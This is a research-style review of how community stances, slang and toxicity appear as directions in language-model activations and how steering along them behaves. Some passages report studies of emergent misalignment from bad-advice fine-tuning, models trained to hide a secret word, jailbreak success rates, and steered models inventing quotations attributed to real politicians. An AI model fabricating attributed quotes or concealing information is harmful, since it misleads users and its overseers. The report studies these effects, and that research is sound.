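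**Masking jargon** means replacing a forum's distinctive words, which NPMI scores can identify, with a neutral placeholder. Any change to a text may lower a probe's score, so the researcher should also mask the same number of ordinary words and compare the two drops. A single list will also miss many distinctive words, as Lucy and Bamman's comparison with members' own glossaries showed. A better procedure, based on unmasking, is to remove the most predictive words, refit the probe, and repeat, tracking how fast the score falls.

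Paraphrasing into plain English removes slang and format together, and a stance probe should give the original and the paraphrase similar scores. This is difficult because activations can reflect shared words more than shared meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* includes a test with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shares most of the original's words but has a different meaning. At every depth, models placed some originals closer to the misleading sentence than to the paraphrase. These errors were most common in the middle layers, even though individual words are hardest to recover there.

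The researcher has to paraphrase both classes, because if a language model rewrites only the forum's posts, the probe can learn to detect the rewriting. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase takes the same position as the original.

Testing a probe on held-out authors controls for personal habits but not for slang, which new authors from the same forum will also use. Testing on held-out topics is more demanding, and matching topics between classes can backfire. In *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025), a classifier had to decide whether two transcripts came from the same speaker. To stop it from relying on subject matter, the harder trials paired the same speaker on different topics and different speakers on the same topic. The classifier seems to have treated a change of topic as evidence of a single speaker. Researchers have to match topics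 in the same way for both classes, or a classifier can use the difference as another clue.

**Matching text volume** requires more than matching the number of users. Minot and colleagues balanced their classes by discarding users from the larger forum, but the average r/NoNewNormal user had written about 21 comments there, compared with about 6 for the average r/CovIdiots user. They combined each user's comments into one text, so the two classes still differed in length, which could have helped a classifier tell them apart.

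### When words are part of the view

The main objection to masking is that people express opinions through their choice of words. A person who calls a policy "climate alarmism" has said what they think of it. If a researcher masks the phrase and the probe's score falls, the probe may have been relying on the slang itself or on the opinion it expresses. Similarly, Milbauer and colleagues' "socialized medicine" and "universal healthcare" can describe the same policy but often signal opposite attitudes towards it.

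This objection seems right, so a drop after masking shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the sceptic. But the objection doesn't apply to every word. A researcher could sort the jargon by checking who uses each term. If members who support climate policy say "trace gas" about as often as those who oppose it, the term is a sign of membership, and masking it removes little information about stance. If only opponents say "climate alarmism", the phrase carries stance, and a good probe should respond to it.

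Paraphrasing controls for vocabulary better than masking. "Exaggerated fear about the climate" expresses the same judgement as "climate alarmism" without the forum's phrase, so a stance probe should still detect that judgement.

Another option is to keep the words but choose texts where they are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this on a different subject, the capabilities an AI system would need to answer a user's request. On a test set of 220 requests with misleading surface words, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, against about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers. So some probes do detect more than surface vocabulary, at least when the property is something a model needs in order to respond.

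None of the studies above included such a test of a close-knit community's stance. The test would need posts that argue against the community in its own jargon and posts by outsiders who agree with it in ordinary English. Zhong and colleagues' bot replies would supply some of the first kind.

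## What happens when a community's text is added to training

A close-knit forum differs from a national party in its jargon, the amount of text it produces and how much its members agree, among other things. Researchers can't tell which of these differences matters by comparing how a finished model represents the two groups. They can get closer to an answer by training several versions of a model on different text and comparing their activations.

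In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for abuse, to a language model's training data. They were studying toxicity, not communities. They suspected that filtering toxic text out of training data, as developers usually do, makes a model's toxicity harder to remove later.

### Training a model with and without 4chan

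Li and colleagues trained the small open model OLMo-1B from scratch on mixtures of C4, a large collection of web pages filtered to remove toxic and low-quality text, and posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the mixture from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

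They tested the models on 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset in which some statements are hostile to one of 13 demographic groups. They recorded the output of every attention head at each statement's last token, then fitted a linear probe for each head to predict whether human raters had judged the statement toxic. They fitted the probes on four-fifths of the statements and measured accuracy on the rest.

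Li and colleagues report this comparison only for the two extremes, 0% and 25% 4chan data. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 4chan data (p = 0.0002), and more of its heads had unusually accurate probes. The researchers put more weight on these heads because their steering method edits only those with the most accurate probes.

The size of the average gain is less clear, because the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference but no units. These figures can't be fractions, since accuracy can't rise by more than 1. They seem most likely to be percentage points, which would mean the probes improved by a little under one point on average.

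The interval also doesn't match the p-value. Under an ordinary normal test, an interval that narrow puts the average about seven standard errors above zero, which would make p far smaller than 0.0002. The p-value implies an interval of roughly 0.44 to 1.41. Both intervals indicate a real but small difference between the models.

The number of heads also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues describe OLMo-1B as having 384 heads, but heads from the same model share a training run. A test across heads can therefore show that two particular models differ, but not that 4chan text reliably produces the difference. That would require many training runs, and there were only two per mixture.

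### Superposition and entanglement

Li and colleagues' explanation for why more text helps starts from what researchers call superposition. Language models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for those features must overlap. Similarly, two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles, so moving a dot along one doesn't change its position along the other, but a third direction has to overlap with at least one of them.

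Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The sign of the cosine doesn't matter because opposite directions share a line, so editing one feature also changes the other.

A result called the Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. For N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest overlap is at least

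√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

Li and colleagues built a toy model with N = 12 features and M = 4 dimensions. Under the bound, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of directions, including each direction with itself, must add up to at least N²/M = 144/4 = 36. Each direction overlaps with itself by 1, so these account for 12. The remaining 24 or more is spread over 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, an average of at least 0.18 or so. The largest square can't be below the average, so at least one pair must overlap by at least √(24/132), or about 0.43.

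The bound applies only to the largest overlap, so one feature could still be at right angles to all the others. The other 11 would then have to share the remaining three dimensions, where their largest overlap would be at least 0.52. A community's view could in principle be separated this way, but the model's other features would have less room.

In their toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a tiny four-layer transformer on data from three random generators, each of which produced four distinct sequences. They counted each sequence as a feature. They gave one generator a smaller share of the data than the other two, varied that share, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. As the scarce sequences became more common, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the others, about 0.8.

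So with more data, the scarce features caught up with the common ones but didn't stand out from them. This supports the volume explanation's claim that scarcity blurs a direction, but it gives no reason to expect a clearer direction for a small forum than for a national party.

It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to a real model. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In OLMo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can be high even if the probe's direction overlaps heavily with another feature's. Real models also have many more dimensions. With 1,024, the number Li and colleagues give for OLMo-1B, the Welch bound never exceeds about 0.03, however many features there are, so a lack of dimensions would not explain large overlaps in such a model.

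### Features that occur together may share a direction

One possible explanation is that overlap can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. When a network had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. The clusters weakened when the network had 800 dimensions, but returned when training also penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does.

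Li and colleagues' toy model couldn't show this effect, because each feature was a whole sequence and no two features occurred together. In a close-knit forum, the slang, the membership and the stance occur together almost all the time. If Prieto and colleagues' result extends to language models, training on more of the forum's posts could push the directions for these three features closer together. The model might then have a very clear direction for "a post from r/climateskeptics" but no separate direction for opposing climate policy.

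### Removing toxicity

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on 4chan made a model easier to detoxify. They shifted the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model wrote, at three different strengths. They used prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and scored the resulting text with Perspective, an automated tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 100 (lower is better). The last column shows cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text.

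| Share of 4chan | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic. At every steering strength, it was less toxic than the model trained only on C4.

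Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, though, because steering also damaged it more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model. In a fairer comparison, between rows with similar losses, the 4chan model is less toxic in three of four cases. With weak steering, both models have a loss of about 2.64, and the 4chan model is less toxic on both sets of prompts. At a loss of about 2.87, the 4chan model with medium steering is far less toxic on ToxiGen than the other model with strong steering (8.19 against 19.82), but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

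Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. At higher shares it rose again, but stayed below that of the C4-only model. Li and colleagues don't report probe accuracies for the 10% mixture, so we can't check whether the model that responded best to steering also had the clearest toxicity direction.

Adding 4chan text to training also lowered toxicity scores under two methods that don't involve directions. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the C4-only model and 27.45 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 39.27 and 37.62. Because the benefit isn't confined to steering, it may have explanations other than a cleaner direction.

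They also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4-only model and 38.5% of the time on the 10% model. With so few prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Three readings of the 4chan result

The volume explanation predicts what Li and colleagues found, since they added toxic text and toxicity became easier for probes to detect. But the 4chan model also trained on 28% more text. Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens on a test of general knowledge, where scores varied only between 31.2% and 32.8%, but they don't report an equal-token comparison for the probes. They also didn't train a model on C4 plus the same amount of text from an ordinary forum, so some of the gain could come from training on more text, or on more informal text.

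The amounts of text are also far larger than a small community would produce. At an average of 50 tokens per post, the imaginary forum with 200,000 posts would supply 10 million tokens, while even the 5% mixture contained about a billion tokens of 4chan text.

The 4chan text may have helped the probes because its language is very different from C4's. A billion tokens of less distinctive text, such as mildly rude restaurant reviews, might have helped much less. Every increase in 4chan text also increased the amount of distinctive text, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

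The evidence for the sceptic's reading is mixed. ToxiGen's statements came from a language model rather than from 4chan, and the dataset was designed to cover implicit hate, which often contains no slurs. The probes therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising the board's slang.

But another of Li and colleagues' tests suggests that vocabulary still plays a part. They fitted new toxicity probes to a separate dataset and listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the C4-only model and 11 in the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are not insults. The C4-only model's list includes "Gay". Abusive writing often targets these groups, so both directions seem partly to track which groups a text mentions.

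Toxicity isn't a stance, because a toxic post can attack either climate scientists or climate sceptics. The direction for toxicity could therefore become clearer without any change in the directions for the board's political views.

It is also hard to tell whether 4chan is close-knit, because its users post anonymously. The usual ways of measuring the density of a reply network and the loyalty of users require knowing which posts come from the same person, and measuring loyalty also requires following that person for months.

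### Fine-tuning on partisan text

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. It costs far less than training from scratch, so researchers have tried it with more communities.

In an early example, *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an old and very small OpenAI language model, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on 4.7 million by Democrats. Each copy then completed sentences such as "Dr. Fauci is a". The most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%) for the Democratic model and "liar" (3.0%) for the Republican model.

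Jiang and colleagues used the sentiment of 1,000 model completions to predict which party's supporters would rate a person or group more highly in a national survey. Across 30 people and groups, the models were right 97.33% of the time. A simpler method, averaging the sentiment of each party's tweets that contained the surname or group name, was right 93.33% of the time, a difference of about one item out of 30.

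The models may also have been repeating tweets rather than expressing a learned viewpoint. Jiang and colleagues found that 65% of the Republican model's generated tweets and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in the training data. The researchers didn't examine activations, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuned models can reproduce partisan opinions.

He, Rao and colleagues (2024) studied communities that had formed naturally in Twitter discussions of the 2020 US election, rather than the two parties. Their fine-tuning method used the connections between communities, but they too compared the models' responses.

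### New directions or old ones

Fine-tuning might create a new direction for a community's view, or it might make the model rely more on a direction it already has. If it mostly reuses existing directions, a forum's stance could share a direction with a mainstream division, and there would be little reason to expect the forum's stance to separate better than the mainstream one.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers leaned right in one version and left in another, but they were dry and defensible, and did not mention parties or politicians or use partisan vocabulary. The fine-tuned models still shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt shifted the original model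 in the same direction, but much less. The original model must therefore have already associated these economic opinions with opinions on other subjects.

Slang can't explain this shift, because the training answers contained none. It may not be purely a shift in stance, however. Graham and colleagues also scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1, on questions designed to draw out hard-right or hard-left views:

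| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning models each became more extreme on both sets of questions. Part of what they learned seems to be a tendency to give extreme answers of any kind.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that start behaving badly in general after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. The researchers found a feature they called the "toxic persona". Activating it in the original model, without any fine-tuning, made the model better at predicting the incorrect advice and worse at predicting nearly all the correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore improve the model's predictions of that advice just by strengthening a feature that already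 exists.

Training on one extremist community's posts can also help a model classify another's texts. *IYKYK* continued training a small text model on about 9 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, or from Stormfront, a white supremacist one. It then fine-tuned the model on mainly jihadist or alt-right texts to classify how urgently a text called for intervention. Incels posts raised the F1 score from 64.6 to 68.1, while with Stormfront posts it was 63.8, although Stormfront is presumably much closer to the alt-right. On a related task, grading how radical a text was, posts from either forum raised the score from 56.4 to 59.6.

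Learning one forum's slang wouldn't help much with jihadist texts, so the model probably learned something broader from the posts. It could have picked up a general sense of extremism, or just become better at handling informal writing. Training a third version on 9 million posts from a gardening forum would help distinguish these explanations.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how activations changed in 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They trained 20 of the models and took the other 13 from earlier experiments. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens.

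The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues translated a difference into the 20 words it most resembled, between 20% and 80% of the words were relevant to that subject. An AI agent with access to these results and a few test questions identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

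*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a similar finding for models fine-tuned to keep a word secret. A linear probe on the activations could identify which of five words a model had been trained to hide, even when the text was unrelated to the word.

The traces separate one model from another, but a stance probe has to separate texts within one model. The traces are therefore not evidence that a close-knit community's text leaves an especially clear stance direction. If fine-tuning on r/climateskeptics shifted the activations of every text equally, as learning jargon that both sides share might, posts for and against climate policy would be no further apart than before.

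The traces also depend on the model seeing almost nothing else during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, since a model fine-tuned on cake recipes can predict them better if it is always biased toward text about cake. Mixing in one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could at best name the broad subject. In one of three models, even the one-to-ten mix removed the traces, though that model also learned the false facts less well. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations left few traces or none.

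Language models usually train on a forum's posts mixed with billions of other documents. Experiments that fine-tune a model on a single community's text therefore probably exaggerate that text's effect.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to compare the stance directions of insular and mainstream communities inside a large language model. Tam and others have measured these directions for mainstream communities, but did not include a close-knit community for comparison.

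The closest available study is Noble and Bernardy (2022), *Conditional Language Models for Community-Level Linguistic Variation*. They trained small language models on Reddit messages and gave each of 510 subreddits its own list of 16 numbers, which training adjusted to help the model predict that subreddit's text. They sampled the same number of messages from each subreddit, so differences in volume can't explain much of what they found.

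They measured the benefit by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Over all the subreddits, the lists reduced the better model's perplexity only from 68.7 to 66.0. The benefit varied widely:

| Subreddit | Perplexity without its list | Perplexity with its list |
|---|---|---|
| r/friendsafari | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| r/Rateme | 60.7 | 45.4 |
| r/summonerschool | 83.3 | 75.4 |
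| r/SkincareAddiction | 58.2 | 56.4 |

Noble and Bernardy found that narrow forums, built around a video game, a sports team or a subculture, tended to benefit most, while general-interest forums such as r/relationships and r/advice benefited least. This supports the distinctive-language explanation, because narrow forums stood out more even with equal amounts of text. But some of the largest gains have little to do with close-knit culture. In r/friendsafari, for example, people arrange to play video games together using messages that follow a rigid format.

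The lists also reflected social ties, since subreddits that shared members tended to write alike. Noble and Bernardy compared the lists with a map of Reddit that other researchers had built purely from who posted where. After they rotated the lists to match the map as well as possible, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 higher than for random lists.

But communities that used similar language didn't necessarily hold similar views. The lists for r/exmormon, where former Mormons discuss the church they left, and r/Catholicism, where practising Catholics discuss theirs, were close together. The model had learned that members of both forums talk about churches, but nothing in particular led it to separate the forums by whether their members were for or against one.

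*The Language of Approval* (2025) compares models trained on one subreddit with a model trained on many, testing how well each predicts which contributions members will approve of. The local models had an AUC 0.10 to 0.23 higher in subreddits such as r/DnD and r/nosleep, but the model trained on many did better in subreddits whose language was distinctive mainly in vocabulary. This suggests that unusual words may matter less than unusual subject matter, and that a forum's own text may be more useful than a large amount of text from elsewhere only if the forum discusses different things or discusses them in a different way.

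### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would vary the amount of text and its wording separately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful template. It fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 medical questions in the same order, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one available, and changed only the share of harmful answers. Each larger share included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. The study also repeated some runs with new random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

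To study stance, researchers could write answers for and against climate policy to the same questions, with each answer in both forum jargon and plain English. They would train some models on the jargon versions and others on the plain ones, varying the amount of this text and adding ordinary text to keep the total constant. They could then fit the same kind of stance probe to every model and test the probes on new posts in plain English.

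If the amount of community text matters most, the probes should improve as it increases, whichever wording the model trained on. If distinctive language makes stances clearer, the probes should do better on models trained on jargon at every amount. If they do better only on test posts that contain the jargon, the sceptic is right that they are detecting the jargon rather than the stance.

Rewriting answers can't change how tightly knit a community is, so testing whether that matters would still need real posts from tightly and loosely knit forums, matched for amount of text and jargon.

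## Whether a well-separated stance is easier to steer

Training on 4chan posts made a small model's toxicity much easier to remove by steering, but made probes for toxicity only slightly more accurate. How accurately a probe detects a property may therefore be a weak guide to how easily steering can control it. If a close-knit community's stance had an unusually well-separated direction, could someone easily turn that stance up or down in a model's answers?

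Several studies have measured the link for personality traits, safety and mainstream politics. They disagree, partly because they measured different things.

### Building and adding a steering vector

The usual way to make a steering vector starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest. One of Braun's questions is a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. To steer a model towards impatience, Braun gave it each question twice, once ending with the letter of the impatient answer and once with the letter of the patient one. Braun then subtracted the second activation from the first and averaged the differences over 250 questions to get the steering vector, s. This is the mean-difference direction with its length kept.

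While the model writes, the researcher changes its activation at one layer:

new activation = old activation + λs

The multiplier λ sets the steering strength. Setting λ = 1 moves the average "patient" activation to the average "impatient" one, and a negative λ moves activations in the opposite direction. The later layers then process the altered activation. A researcher can also steer with a probe's weights instead of the vector s.

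Braun scored the result by comparing the model's logits for the two answers. (A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability.) Steerability is the slope of the line relating λ to the average difference between the two logits. With a slope of 2, raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds of the impatient answer by e², or about 7.4, on a typical question.

Steering fails on many individual answers, which averages don't show. In Braun's tests, it moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

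### Two studies that find a link

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here ‖s‖ is the length of the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two classes, each summed over all dimensions. The correlation between SNR and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models.

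Each data point was one dataset at one layer, so the correlation could arise partly because some layers are better than others for every dataset. Comparing a forum with a national party means comparing datasets at the same layer. With layer effects removed, the correlations were still 0.64 to 0.79.

Braun reached a similar conclusion using d' on 36 datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B. Behaviours with a higher d' along the line between the class averages had steeper slopes and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

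Braun also found that fitted directions completely separated the two classes even for behaviours where steering worked poorly. This is weaker evidence than it looks that separation isn't enough for good steering, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the directions, too few to rule out a perfect split by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

### A study that finds no link

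In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including extraversion, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so this result would be unlikely if the true correlation were 0.7.

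Bas and Novak describe their measure as the size of the difference between positive and negative activations. Unlike SNR and d', it doesn't account for how widely the activations scatter. The tight and loose pairs of groups from the start of this report show why this omission could matter. In both pairs, the group averages are 2 units apart along a single line. The last two columns give the share of texts from the lower group that fall on the upper group's side of the midpoint, before and after adding the steering vector.

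| | Distance | Spread | d' | SNR | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| Loose pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |

The same push carries 68% of the texts across the midpoint in the tight pair but only 38% in the loose pair. Distance alone predicts no difference, but d' and SNR are both higher for the tight pair. If behaviours differed mainly in spread, a study would find a link between separation and ease of steering by measuring SNR but not by measuring distance alone.

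Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated steerability with the numerator of the SNR formula alone, the squared distance, across the 26 persona datasets. The table gives the ordinary correlation followed by the rank correlation.

| Model | Squared distance alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
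| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, steerability has a correlation of −0.03 with distance and 0.70 with SNR. But the rank correlation for distance on that model is 0.49, which suggests that a few extreme cases lowered the ordinary correlation. Bas and Novak's rank correlation was −0.12. On the Qwen and Gemma models, distance alone predicts steerability fairly well. Ignoring spread therefore explains at most part of the conflict.

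The studies also define success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how much the model's answers changed as λ rose. Bas and Novak used the average trait score that an AI judge gave the steered answers, so a behaviour the model already showed would score well even if steering did nothing. They also tried strengths of up to 20, and the text became incoherent at high strengths. If their averages include those settings, they partly measure how quickly steering toward each behaviour makes the text incoherent.

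Finally, they may not have tested activations at all. In describing their statistics, they say they correlated steering success with the difference in *trait scores* between the positive and negative examples. Their result is weak evidence against a link between separation and steering, but a good reason not to judge a steering vector by its length.

### Long vectors and noisy vectors

A steering vector can be long simply because the researcher had too few examples. Suppose the researcher averages n independent texts from each side, and S is the SNR that unlimited text would give. Random error gets added to the true difference, and in thousands of dimensions it points almost at right angles to it. The estimated vector is then about

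√(1 + 1/(nS))

times as long as the true one, and its cosine similarity with the true direction is 1 divided by that number. If S is 0.02, the figures are:

| Texts per side | Length relative to the true difference | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

More text makes the vector shorter and more accurate. Bas and Novak found that the differences shrank and steering improved as they added examples.

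Noise also inflates the measured SNR by 1/n, where n is the number of texts per side. If the true SNR is 0.02, the measured value would be 0.03 for a forum with 100 texts per side and 0.0201 for a party with 10,000. A small community can therefore look easier to steer only because the researcher has less of its text.

Similar writing among a community's members would help a little. The South African anti-vaccine users' vectors had about 6% less spread than the pro-vaccine users'. If the spread of a model's activations were smaller by the same amount and their averages stayed the same, SNR would rise by about 13%.

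Bhattarai and Alhanai also think that SNR predicts steering because it shows how well the steering vector recovers the true direction. To test this, they generated artificial activations with a known true direction. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction, and almost no correlation with how much the features in the artificial space could overlap.

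In that simulation, only the target feature differed on average between the two classes, but posts from a forum and posts from outsiders differ in more than stance. Suppose the averages are 1 unit apart in stance and 3 units apart in slang, along directions at right angles. The mean-difference vector then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the stance direction, and adding it moves slang three times as far as stance. The SNR would be excellent, but collecting more posts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong mixture.

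The multiple-choice datasets avoid this problem because both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer. Their correlations therefore may not hold for vectors built from a community's own posts.

### Readable directions that steer badly

A direction can separate two classes of text and still have little effect on what the model writes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push into three factors:

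change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the rest of the model reacts to movement along the direction. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for words that express the concept. Alignment is whether steering promotes those words or unrelated ones. Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so steering towards a concept suppressed it.

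In the models that Shafran and Geva tested, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at a typical layer, out of several thousand, and these directions changed with the context. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity to affect the output than linear probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. This suggests that steering depends on more than how well a concept is separated.

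*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked where the model's output step could already decode the concept from the activation. Some concepts were present in earlier layers but not in a form that the output step could use, and steering there had no effect.

Mean differences don't always steer best, however. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B when it faced conflicting instructions. The mean-difference direction separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530. Automatic scores can also be misleading, since one of the paper's settings scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were stuck in repetition loops.

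### Steering along the partisan direction

Tam provides the fullest example of steering with a political direction. The data are congressional tweets from September 2016 to February 2023. Probes on the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B predicted the author's party little better than chance, but by layer 14 the AUC had passed 0.92. Tam steered at layer 18, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for a change to spread.

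The probe's AUC of 0.945 at that layer fell only to 0.935 under cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the probe on tweets left out of its training. Tam doesn't mention keeping all of a politician's tweets on the same side of each split, so some of the probe's performance could come from recognising individual accounts.

Tam gave the model 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about disputed policies, and changed its activations by 15% to 30% of their length. Tam reports three kinds of change:

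- **Reversed stances.** Steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". Steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers".
- **A changed register.** Bernie Sanders became "a champion of the working class" or "the radical left".
- **Invented quotations.** The model attributed made-up statements to real people who suited the side, such as a tax warning from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks.

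The paper gives examples but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts changed in each way. Of the five policy and politician prompts it prints, only the ones on Medicare for All and the minimum wage clearly reverse. Both versions of the Obamacare sentence oppose repeal. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the leftward version quotes Barack Obama calling the idea a "grave threat", although adding justices was a proposal from the left. The rightward version calls it a power grab by Trump and then argues that enlarging the court would be constitutional. A direction that simply represented stance shouldn't produce completions like these.

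It is also unclear how much steering caused the fabrications. Small models often make up sources without steering, and the printed examples don't include the unsteered model's output for comparison. One fabrication, a newspaper byline, appeared when Tam removed the partisan component entirely.

Removing the component didn't reliably produce neutral text either. The Sanders sentence became a plain biography, but the model still described Medicare for All as a step back for patients. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore it.

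Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts that weren't overtly political. When asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. Party labels are associated with culture as well as policy positions, and steering along a direction fitted to those labels seems to shift both.

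Tam's study reports steering only with the probe's direction, so it doesn't show that better separation leads to better steering, but it does complicate the earlier correlations. The parties are not far apart along the mean-difference direction, the kind Braun used, where the AUC of 0.715 corresponds to a d' of about 0.8. Yet steering along the probe's direction, where d' is 1.94, visibly changed the text. Repeating the 150 prompts with the mean-difference direction at matched strength would show which direction gives more control.

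### The same direction in other political tasks

A direction that changes how a model completes political sentences might not change how it votes. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used three tasks to test the liberal–conservative directions that Kim and colleagues had found from lawmakers' names.

In the first, models judged whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 called more statements conservative when pushed left and more liberal when pushed right, as if it were judging them from its new position. The table shows the correlation between rightward steering and judging statements liberal or conservative when Zhang changed between 8 and 96 attention heads. Under Zhang's reading of the scores, negative numbers mean that pushing a model left made it call more statements conservative.

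| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
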